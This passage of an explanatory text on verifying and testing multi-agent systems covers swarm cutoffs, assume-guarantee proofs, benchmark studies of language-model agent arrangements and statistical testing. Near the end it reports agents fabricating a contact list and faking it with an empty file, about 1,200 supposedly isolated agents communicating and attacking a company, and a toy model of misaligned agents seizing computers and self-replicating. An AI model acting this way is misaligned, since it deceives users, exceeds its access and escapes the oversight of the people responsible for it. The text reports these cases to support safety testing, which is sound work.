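*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) identifies three further classes, based on how agents interact with one another and with their environment. For each class, it gives a procedure that looks for a cutoff, which is a size $c$ such that every larger group satisfies the property exactly when a group of $c$ agents does. If the procedure finds one, the designer needs to check only the sizes up to $c$.

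### A cutoff of three

Suppose a charging station has two bays and a lamp that is green while at least one bay is empty. A robot looks at the lamp and, if it is green, drives to the station and enters. The station must never contain more than two robots.

A group needs at least three robots to violate the property. Three robots violate it if they all look while the lamp is green and then all drive in. Any larger group can fail in the same way, because the extra robots can stay away.

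The designer repairs the rule so that a robot reserves a bay at the moment it sees the green light, and the lamp turns red once both bays are reserved. Write the state as the number of robots away, on their way and charging. Three robots starting from (3,0,0) can reach only five other states:

- (2,1,0)
- (2,0,1)
- (1,2,0)
- (1,1,1)
- (1,0,2)

None of these has three robots charging, so the repaired rule is safe for three.

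The rule is also safe for 300 robots. If a group of 300 had a run that ended with three robots charging, we could delete every move made by the other 297. Those robots only reserved bays and gave them back, so without them the lamp would be green at least as often, and the remaining three could make the same moves as before. That would be a failing run for three robots, which the check has ruled out. The cutoff is therefore three for both versions of the rule.

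The argument holds only if the deleted robots did not contribute to the failure. Suppose the station also had a rule that opened its gate to all robots once ten were waiting. Deleting the waiting robots would then remove the cause of the failure, and checks with up to ten robots would not reveal it. A cutoff has to be large enough to trigger every rule that depends on the number of robots.

### The alpha algorithm at every size

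Kouvaros and Lomuscio automated this kind of reasoning and applied it to the alpha algorithm. They modelled one robot in full detail and replaced all the others with a record of the states that at least one of them occupies. The record doesn't include how many robots are in each state, so the same finite model covers a swarm of 3 robots and a swarm of 3,000.

If the property holds in this abstract model, it holds for groups of every size. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the abstract model also permits some runs that no real group could produce. The program then looks for a cutoff by testing whether some number of fully modelled robots can reproduce everything in the corresponding abstract model, but this search may never end.

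For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the procedure stopped at three robots after about nine minutes. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds and showed that one of them can permanently lose contact with the swarm, so the algorithm can fail in every swarm of three or more. (The article gives the threshold as $\alpha = 2$, but its counterexample counts a pair of robots as connected, which fits $\alpha = 1$.) Direct checking took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time at seven.

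The result shows that a failing run exists, but not how likely one is. In the counterexample, all the robots start on the same square, two drive east and one drives west. If each robot picks one of four directions at random, two will go one way and the third the opposite way in 12 of the 64 combinations, or 19% of the time. In a swarm of 40, one robot would set off in the opposite direction to the other 39 about once in $10^{22}$ starts. Larger swarms can also lose robots in other ways, and Dixon and colleagues note that they did not stay together in every simulation. Working out how often this happens calls for probabilistic methods.

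Some properties hold only in large groups. For example, one algorithm that moves a swarm towards a light source typically needs at least five robots. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure for deciding whether a swarm has such a property and prove that it is always correct for their class of models. They apply it to the beta algorithm, an improved successor to alpha. Their *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* also uses one abstract model for groups of any size, in this case for agents that try to agree on an opinion. Both methods give guarantees rather than the averages that mean-field methods predict for language models, but they require agents to follow an explicit rule.

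### Proving a system one agent at a time

A cutoff is most useful when the agents are alike. When they differ, a designer can try to prove properties of each agent separately and combine the results. Each proof shows that an agent behaves in a certain way (the guarantee) if the rest of the system behaves in a certain way (the assumption). The designer must then show that the other agents' guarantees imply each agent's assumption. Twenty agents with five states each would need 20 small checks instead of one check of $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint states.

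Suppose that robots A and B carry a long plank and neither may ever drive faster than 1 metre per second. They take turns. Each sets its speed to the number in its partner's last message, then sends its own speed. The designer proves two statements:

1. If A has never received a number above 1, A drives at 1 or less and sends a number no greater than 1.
2. If B has never received a number above 1, B drives at 1 or less and sends a number no greater than 1.

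The two proofs can rely on each other without being circular, because a robot breaks its guarantee only after receiving a number above 1, which means that its partner broke its own guarantee earlier. If both robots start at 0.8, neither can be the first to break its guarantee, so both stay within the limit forever.

Suppose an engineer replaces B with a newer model that reports its speed in kilometres per hour. B is driving at 0.8 metres per second and sends 2.88. A speeds up to 2.88 metres per second and sends that number. B matches A's speed and sends 10.4. After two messages from B, the robots are trying to drive at ten times the speed limit.

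A's program hasn't changed, and the first statement is still true. The newer B would also pass a test that it never drives faster than 1 if A never sends a number above 1, because this test checks only B's speed and not the number B sends, which A relied on. This one false assumption has removed the guarantee for both robots, and A is the first to break the speed limit even though its program is correct.

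Circular reasoning of this kind works for safety properties but can fail for liveness. Suppose robots A and B each wait for the other to start moving, and then start too. "A eventually moves if B does" and "B eventually moves if A does" are both true, yet both robots stand still forever. The reasoning fails because there is no first mistake to rule out. The designer has to break the circle, for instance by having A start after ten seconds whether or not B has moved.

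In practice, the hard part is finding assumptions strong enough to prove the guarantee and weak enough for the other agents to satisfy. No other agent guarantees an assumption about the physical world, such as a maximum message delay.

### What each direction of design contributes

Top-down design starts with the property to be verified, and it often supplies the structure of the proof too. For example, when a designer projects a message protocol onto its participants, each participant's part specifies what it will send, and the others can assume they will receive it. The agent models are less reliable, because they may leave out some of what the real robots do.

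Bottom-up design provides the agents' exact rules. Dixon and colleagues, for instance, could base their model on a state machine that roboticists had already drawn. But local rules don't define the group's purpose. In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues say it is very difficult to specify a swarm's overall behaviour in terms of its robots' behaviour.

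The alpha algorithm shows how easily a property can fail to capture what it is meant to check. The property is meant to check that the swarm stays together, but it requires only that every robot keeps reconnecting to at least one other. Four robots can satisfy this by splitting into two pairs that drive apart forever. Dixon acknowledges in her slides that the property isn't exactly what the swarm needs. This didn't matter with two or three robots, which are too few to form two separate groups of at least two. With more robots, the check could have succeeded even if the swarm had divided.

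### Language-model agents

Verifying language-model agents is difficult from the first step, modelling the agent, because nobody can list a language model's states and the replies that follow from each. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that 15 check an agent's plan before it runs, but most of these checks need a finite workflow graph defined in advance. Only one study used a probabilistic model, although language models' outputs are partly random. No approach was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

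Even with a finite model of each agent, putting several together makes verification harder in a precise sense. Take the question of whether a system can ever reach a bad state:

| System | Difficulty of the question |
|---|---|
| One agent with all its states listed | Solvable in time roughly proportional to the number of states and transitions |
| Several agents, each with its own list | PSPACE-complete |
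| Any number of agents | Undecidable in general |

PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result in the second row also follows from using agents to store a tape. Fifty agents can imitate a computer with 50 squares of memory, so predicting the agents is as hard as predicting that computer. No known method answers every such question in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that none exists. If they are right, the time needed to check a system grows faster than any polynomial in the number of agents in the worst case, although particular systems may still be easy to check.

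Developers can verify a system without modelling its language model by assuming that the language model might take any action the surrounding software allows. A property proved under this assumption holds whichever language model they use. They can verify permissions this way, as well as message protocols that ordinary software enforces.

Suppose a support agent can read customer records and write to a shared notebook, and a marketing agent can read the notebook and send email outside the company. The requirement is that customer records never leave the company by email. Each agent meets this requirement on its own, since the support agent can't send email and the marketing agent can't open the records. But the two together can violate it, because the support agent can copy a record into the notebook and the marketing agent can then email it.

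A program can find this path by drawing an arrow wherever one agent can pass information to another and following the arrows from the records. With 20 agents there are at most 380 arrows between agents, so the check is almost instant. It ignores the order of events and what each agent knows at the time, which makes it fast but can also cause false alarms. For instance, it could flag a notebook that the software always empties before the marketing agent opens it.

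If the developer removes the marketing agent's access to the notebook, and no other path remains, the requirement holds whatever the agents do. This guarantee depends on the software enforcing the permissions and on the graph including every channel. For example, it would fail if the graph left out a temporary folder that both agents can use.

This check works for any number of agents if permissions belong to roles. A second support agent can pass information only where the first one could, so it adds no new path from the records to the outside. One agent per role is then a cutoff, and an orchestrator can start any number of agents in the existing roles without another check. If it can also create new roles or grant permissions while the system runs, the graph is no longer fixed and the developer has to repeat the check after every change.

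## How much structure to fix for language-model agents

A permissions check limits where information can go, but developers of language-model agents must also decide how to divide the work. Broadly, they can fix each agent's role and the order of the steps, often with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and collects or checks their results. ChatDev, a system for writing software, gives its agents the jobs of a development team and passes the work through fixed phases. Alternatively, developers can give the task to a group of peers and let each agent decide what to contribute.

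### How the two options relate to top-down and bottom-up design

Fixed roles loosely resemble top-down design, and self-organising peers loosely resemble bottom-up design. A prompt that tells an agent to act as code reviewer determines very little about what the review will contain, unlike a boid's three rules, which determine its next acceleration exactly. Even a fixed workflow therefore consists of agents whose responses nobody has specified.

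A response in the wrong format can stop a workflow at its first step. AgentVerse, which assembles a team for each task, begins by prompting a language model to list a fixed number of agents in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) analysed error logs from AgentVerse running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, which often broke the required format. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures were format errors and the rest were wrong answers. This was an outlier among the cases tested, but it shows that specifying a step in advance doesn't ensure that the agent can carry it out.

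Fixing the order of the steps removes one source of variation. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that, from the same starting conditions, a group may adopt different plans depending on whether agent A or agent B proposes first. Always letting A go first avoids that difference, but A's proposal may still vary from run to run.

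The comparison is also loose because developers seldom derive the roles from the requirement and often copy them from human organisations instead. An orchestrator then divides the work at run time, so the division can't be verified beforehand. Unlike boids, whose rules don't mention the flock, peers usually know the global requirement, because each peer's prompt can state what the group has to deliver.

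### Five arrangements on six sets of tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a paper they later revised and extended, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
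- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds, and each can exchange messages with all the others.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages with one another.

The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining one language model, one arrangement and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). All used the same prompts and tools. The table gives each benchmark's best and worst group, with the change in success rate relative to the single agent.

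| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 32% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 63% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
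| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and groups, the change from using several agents was only −0.3%, but the differences on particular tasks were very large. Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the logs. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined three useful reports.

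The comparison was meant to give every arrangement the same computing budget, but the paper's figures cast doubt on whether it did. A single agent had at most 10 iterations per task, whereas a centralised group could use 45 (three agents, three iterations each, five rounds). Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and centralised groups in 46.3%, but the centralised groups achieved only about a third as much success per token (the word or word fragment in which language models process text). They therefore seem to have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the losses in planning are more striking because they occurred despite the extra computation, and part of the gain in finance may come from that computation rather than from coordination.

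### When another agent stops helping

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Their detailed results for software repair and command-line work fit this well. In all nine cases where the single agent solved fewer than 45% of the tasks, at least one kind of group did better. A group did better in only one of the nine cases where the single agent solved 45% or more.

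Chance could produce some of this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, which gives it a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. A lucky run by the single agent can raise its score above both 45% and the groups' scores, and an unlucky run can lower it below both.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. All 260 results come from six benchmarks, so Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis to allow for this. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate remained significant, and they took this to confirm the rule. But that coefficient is positive, which shows only that groups also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. A different coefficient tests the rule by measuring whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.105).

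The rule is still a good reason to test a single agent first. That test needs few resources, and without it a developer can't tell whether using several agents contributed to a group's good score. *ToMAS* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that the simpler system generally performs better when cost and computation are equal.

### Poor at forecasting scores, good at picking the winner

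Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from its model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the equation accounted for 37.3% of the variation in success rates ($R^2 = 0.373$). Its typical error is therefore about 21% smaller than the error from always predicting the overall average, since $\sqrt{1-0.373} \approx 0.79$.

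Almost all of this comes from information that has little to do with how the agents coordinate. An equation that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding Kim and colleagues' measures of coordination, the single agent's score and the interactions between all these quantities raised it by 0.013.

Yet the full equation picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a method that uses only model capability. The equation can pick the best arrangement even when its predictions are inaccurate, because the choice depends only on which prediction is highest. If it predicts 40% for a single agent and 50% for a centralised group, and the true figures are 20% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high but the choice is still right.

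This is a prediction about averages, one of the four grades of predictability. It can help a developer choose an arrangement for a kind of task, but it does not guarantee that the chosen group will complete a particular task. The 87% is also limited to familiar benchmarks, because the equation was fitted to results from other configurations on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates for a new kind of task is much harder.

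In a web research test with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), the equation ranked the wrong structure first. It predicted that the hybrid group would succeed 56% of the time, but the hybrid groups reached only 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised group did best with each model. The equation gave identical predictions for all three models because they had the same capability score, so this is closer to one mistake than three. It is still a reason for caution in applying the equation to the next generation of models.

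### The arithmetic of checking

An orchestrator can check the other agents' work as well as assign it. Suppose a task has ten subtasks, an agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole task fails with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Now suppose that a checker examines each subtask, catches 80% of the errors and has them corrected. The failure rate per subtask falls to 1%, and the whole task fails with probability

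$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10.$$

The checker's errors may not be independent of the agents' errors, especially if both run on the same language model. If half of the agents' errors come from a misreading of the task that the checker shares, the checker never catches those. If it catches 80% of the other half, 3% of subtasks still go wrong and the whole task fails 26% of the time.

Errors are probably harder to find in a large finished product than in a small piece, so a single check at the end may catch a smaller share of them than ten separate checks would. If the single check caught 80% of failed results and had them corrected, it could do as well as the ten, reducing the failure rate from 40% to 8%. If it caught only 60%, the task would fail 16% of the time. Late corrections also take more work, because other agents may already have built on the mistake.

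Without a checker, the failure rate in this example rises from 5% for a subtask to 40% for the task, an amplification of eight. The amplification can't exceed ten, the number of subtasks, because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. With one subtask per agent, amplification therefore can't exceed the number of agents.

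However, a single agent that did all ten subtasks with the same error rate would also fail 40% of the time, so dividing the work doesn't cause this amplification. The group does worse only if the division creates new errors. For instance, if each of nine handovers garbles something essential 2% of the time, the group fails 50% of the time, or 1.25 times as often as the single agent.

### What an amplification of 17.2 measures

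Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised groups. They attribute the first figure to individual mistakes that spread unchecked to the final output. Their independent groups had only three agents, so by the argument above, 17.2 can't be the ratio of the group's failure rate to that of one of its agents.

It also doesn't measure how often the group fails compared with an agent working alone. Across all the benchmarks, independent groups failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio for centralised groups was 1.0. Kim and colleagues define an amplification factor for whole tasks as this ratio, and they put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

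The 17.2 is a separate "trace-level" measure. Kim and colleagues describe it as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, estimated from tokens in the execution logs. It can't be total work, because independent groups took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Coordination failures also seem an unlikely cause, since the independent agents never exchange messages and the paper records a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. In the fitted equation, the measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

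The figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many errors an orchestrator would prevent. The paper's counts of different kinds of error provide more direct evidence. Agents in independent groups left out already established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised groups. Coordination also causes errors, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised groups, 3.2% in decentralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated communication rules.

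In the preprint *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) presents theorems about how a group's structure amplifies errors and reports that they agree qualitatively with published benchmarks. Qualitative agreement can support a ranking of structures, but not a particular amplification factor.

### Letting agents choose their roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared four procedures that differ in whether agents choose their own roles, which Kim and colleagues' arrangements were not designed to test. In a pilot, eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini worked on complex planning and negotiation tasks.

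| Procedure | How agents get their roles | What they see before choosing or starting | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | Their assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each chooses, in a fixed order | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each announces an intention, then chooses | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose at once | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

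The score comes from another language model, which rates each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, then divides the total by 16. In a later comparison with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential procedure scored 0.875 (14 points out of 16) and the coordinator 0.767 (just over 12). The sequential procedure had a similar advantage with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

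The best-performing design combines top-down and bottom-up design, because the developer fixes the order and the agents choose their roles. Full autonomy did worst in the pilot. When all the agents chose at once, they couldn't see what the others were about to do and duplicated one another's roles.

However, the sequential procedure differs from the coordinator in two ways. Its agents choose their own roles, and they read their predecessors' finished work, whereas the coordinator's agents work in parallel. The second difference might explain the whole result, and Dochkina attributes the advantage mainly to the information that finished work provides. A fairer test of self-chosen roles would keep the fixed order and have someone else assign the roles. The sequential procedure is also slow, since the last of 16 agents can't start until the other 15 have finished.

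Another experiment compared self-chosen and fixed roles more directly, using groups of eight agents. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with self-chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while groups running on GLM-5 scored 0.519 with self-chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need fixed roles and stronger ones do better without them. However, the difference for Claude is only a third of a point out of 16, and the conclusion is based on one stronger model and one weaker one. The comparison with the coordinator also counts GLM-5 as a "strong" model, so it is unclear where the threshold between weak and strong lies.

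Caution is also warranted because the study is a single-author preprint and its tasks are synthetic. No people rated the solutions, and a language model acting as judge may favour long answers. The abstract describes an experiment with 25,000 tasks, but the table of experiments adds up to 20,810.

Dochkina also measured quality rather than predictability. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments, so nobody could have listed in advance who would do what, but the quality of the results may still have been steady. On simple tasks, groups of 64 to 256 agents had an average quality score of about 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. But a developer choosing between a coordinator and the sequential procedure would also need to know how often each produces a very poor solution, which the average scores don't show.

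Going from 64 to 256 agents multiplied the cost by 4.6 without significantly changing quality, and at 256 about 45% of the agents abstained. Scores were already close to the maximum of 1, so these tasks left little room for extra agents to help.

### Failures of specification and failures of interaction

Average scores don't show why groups of agents fail. To find out, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces (records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces. They agreed closely on how to apply it (kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the list to all 1,642 traces.

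| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), wrong checks (9.1%) |

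On this count, specification and system design cause more failures than interaction does. But the first category also includes agents that ignore instructions they have received. In those cases the specification may be clear and the language model at fault, so a better specification could probably prevent less than 44.2% of failures. The two categories are also hard to separate, because an agent that drifts off the task may be responding to a confusing message or to a vague role.

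Better structure did help ChatDev, a system that already had plenty of it. Cemri and colleagues kept the same language model and reported a gain of 9.4% from clearer roles and 15.6% from a change that included checking the program against the overall purpose of the task. ChatDev already had agents that checked the code, but checks can be superficial. For example, a chess program can compile without errors and still allow illegal moves. In the checking arithmetic, a checker that only tests whether the program compiles has a high catch rate for compilation errors and a catch rate of zero for illegal moves.

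Two later papers use this taxonomy, but neither clearly replicates its percentages. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a breakdown of failures in its own agents' runs, yet its figures match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal place, so they don't amount to a second measurement. Kim and colleagues used the taxonomy to define four error types of their own, so their rates are hard to compare with the original percentages.

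*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines whether a developer can predict the kind of failure a system will have from the arrangement of its agents alone. Its agents estimated probabilities for forecasting questions. In one case, agents that criticised one another's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents working in a fixed sequence gave a confident answer because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper judges it feasible to predict failures at the level of these broad types, but its examples explain failures that had already happened. A proper test would predict the failures of a new arrangement before running it.

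The second case also shows a risk in Dochkina's sequential procedure. Each agent benefits from reading finished work only if that work is sound or the agent notices that it isn't. *ToMAS* reports that agents often fail to combine what they know even when they receive each other's messages, so having every agent read everything doesn't ensure that the group uses it.

### Which parts to put in code

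Developers can leave some decisions to the language model and fix others in ordinary software. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* describes a system built this way to investigate the causes of faults. A language model reasons about what might have caused what, while conventional code tracks the investigation, determines when it ends and controls how the results are verified. According to the paper, this eliminates system design and verification failures, which together make up 67.7% of all failures.

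That is too optimistic as a general estimate. Code can stop an agent that keeps running after it has finished, and it can block an answer until a check has run. But it can't make a language model follow every instruction, or provide a meaningful check when nobody knows how to test the answer. A run may also have several faults, so removing one doesn't always make it succeed.

Checking each agent's work is useful but doesn't replace checking the whole result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, as with the two plank-carrying robots that reported their speeds in different units.

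Code can guarantee certain things about how a run proceeds. Suppose a workflow has five steps, calls one agent at each, and allows up to two retries per step if the answer fails a check. It can never make more than 15 calls, whatever the agents write, so the developer can put a limit on its cost before the first run. A group of agents that decides when to stop has no such limit unless the surrounding software imposes one. But the developer can learn how often the workflow produces a correct answer only by running it on realistic tasks.

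## Testing the assembled system and monitoring it in use

For most groups of language-model agents, developers have neither a proof nor a reliable prediction of how the whole group will behave, so they have to run it to find out, first in tests and later in use with safeguards. Testing each agent separately is a natural first step, but it misses the interactions between them.

### Why sound agents can form an unsafe system

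In mid-2025, four language-model agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. All four searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

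Testing each agent separately might have found an invented fact and an unnecessary file, both ordinary faults. But the four-day search also needed a shared folder, several agents and enough time for the belief to spread. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, and warn that agents which pass their own tests may still form an unsafe system. Such failures often develop over many rounds, so tests that use single questions and answers will generally miss them.

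Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together in a closed environment, with the configuration and infrastructure that the developer intends to deploy. Testers should start with few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions, then gradually increase both. They should also introduce faults, such as an unavailable agent, a corrupted answer, a delayed reply or two tools that contradict each other, and observe whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. For example, a tester could guard against a repeat of the AI Village failure by planting an empty file with a convincing name and measuring how long the agents treat it as real.

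Even a test of the whole system differs from deployment. Reid and colleagues note that agents and the links between them may change after the test, that agents adapt to one another, and that existing methods rely on simplified simulations. This gap between testing and deployment resembles the reality gap in robotics.

### A procedure for testing a group

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose measures of the whole group before the first run.
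2. Run the full configuration many times.
3. Vary the number of agents, the network that connects them and the failures they face.
4. Look for sudden changes in the results, and add runs where they occur.
5. State the result as a statistical claim, together with the conditions tested.

Suppose 20 robots deliver medicines in a hospital and share two lifts. A robot passes its own tests if it finds the right room and avoids obstacles. Measures for the group could include the share of deliveries that arrive within ten minutes, the longest wait for a lift and whether the robots ever block a corridor. Choosing the measures in advance prevents testers from picking out a chance result afterwards. If they compare two identical versions of the system on 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

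The third step can require many runs. Five group sizes, four networks and six kinds of failure make 120 combinations, so testing each one 300 times would take 36,000 runs. Testers can begin with 20 runs of each combination and then concentrate on those where the results change quickly. If 98% of deliveries arrive on time with 20 robots, 97% with 25 and 60% with 30, groups of 26 to 29 need further runs more than groups of 20 do.

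An average can look normal until the group is very close to a tipping point. The spread between runs and the time the group takes to recover from a small disturbance may give earlier warning. The spread was very large near the tipping points in Baumann and Starnini's cascades. In the opinion model of De Marzo and colleagues, recovery slows as the majority force $\beta$ rises towards the tipping point at 1. If all agents update together, a small lead for one opinion halves in one round when $\beta$ is 0.5, in about 7 rounds when it is 0.9 and in about 69 when it is 0.99. A tester can create such a lead and time how long it lasts. This won't warn of every sudden change, because a group that recovers quickly from small disturbances may still not recover from a large one.

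### What 300 faultless runs establish

The limit of about 1 in 100 for the 300 collision-free boid flights comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 independent runs without a failure would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a system fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is just under 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under 1%. If each run represents one day in a hospital, a rate near 1% would mean three or four failures a year. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper limit rises to 1.6%, and with two it rises to 2.1%.

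After fixing the cause of a failure, a tester has to start counting runs again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The same applies when a developer changes a prompt or switches to a new version of the language model.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If the tester divides the 300 runs equally among six conditions, the limit of 1% holds for an even mixture of them. Each condition has had only 50 runs, which support a limit of about 5.8% for that condition. A hospital that mostly operates under one of the six conditions should therefore use the higher figure.

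Finally, the runs have to be independent. If agents keep a shared notebook from one run to the next, a single early entry could affect all the later runs. Agents may also be connected without the developer's knowledge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating. Any prediction that assumed these agents were independent was therefore invalid.

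### Why a small trial can mislead

The aggregation rule that gathers 20 robots but not 15 shows that a group can fail because it is too small. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a theoretical case in which a small group of misaligned AI agents is harmless but a large one is dangerous. The agents try to gain unauthorised access to computers and run more agents on them.

In each period, a population of $N$ agents makes one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$. Success adds an average of $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. In the same period, a fraction $\mu$ of the existing agents is lost, for instance because somebody shuts them down. The expected change in the population is therefore

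$$N\bigl[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\bigr],$$

and the population grows if $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If each agent worked alone, its chance of success wouldn't depend on $N$, so there would be no critical population size. But if agents share their discoveries, a larger population may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

$$p(N) = 1 - (1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate at the tested size $N_0$, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the majority force) measures how much the agents gain from collaborating in larger numbers.

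In their worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.035 and growth requires a success rate of 20%. The population declines at the tested size, but the threshold is

$$16 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463.$$

A larger population grows, although no individual agent has become more capable.

The threshold is very sensitive to $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ lowers it to 86 agents, and halving $\beta$ raises it to about 13,400. Small trials are also a poor way to measure $\beta$. In this example, 8 agents would succeed 7.8% of the time and 16 agents 10% of the time. A tester would need about 2,600 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

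Whether there is a threshold depends on the assumed formula, in which the success rate keeps rising towards 100% as the population grows. If the rate levelled off at 15%, populations of every size would shrink. The model also assumes that computing resources don't run out and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

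Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact formula, is to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how capability changes, and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents.

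### Testing whether the agents act as a group

Testers may also need to know whether agents are coordinating at all. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether a group is more than a collection of individuals by asking how well its present state predicts its future. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, measured in bits. One of Riedl's scores is

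$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is a quantity for the whole group at time $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ does at that time. The score is positive if the group quantity predicts its own next value better than the separate agents do when their contributions are added up.

Suppose that two agents each show red or green, with both colours equally common, and $V$ is the number showing red:

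| Behaviour of the two agents | Information from the group | Sum of information from each agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours look random, but rounds in which they match alternate with rounds in which they differ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Both always show the same colour, which rarely changes | About 1 bit | About 2 bits | About −1 |
| They ignore each other, and each rarely changes colour | About 1.5 bits | About 1 bit | About 0.5 |

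The first pair is coordinated in a way that can't be seen from either agent's behaviour alone. The second pair is also perfectly coordinated but has a negative score, because the two agents provide the same information and the formula subtracts it twice. The third pair has a positive score without any coordination, so the sign of the score doesn't reliably show whether two agents are coordinated.

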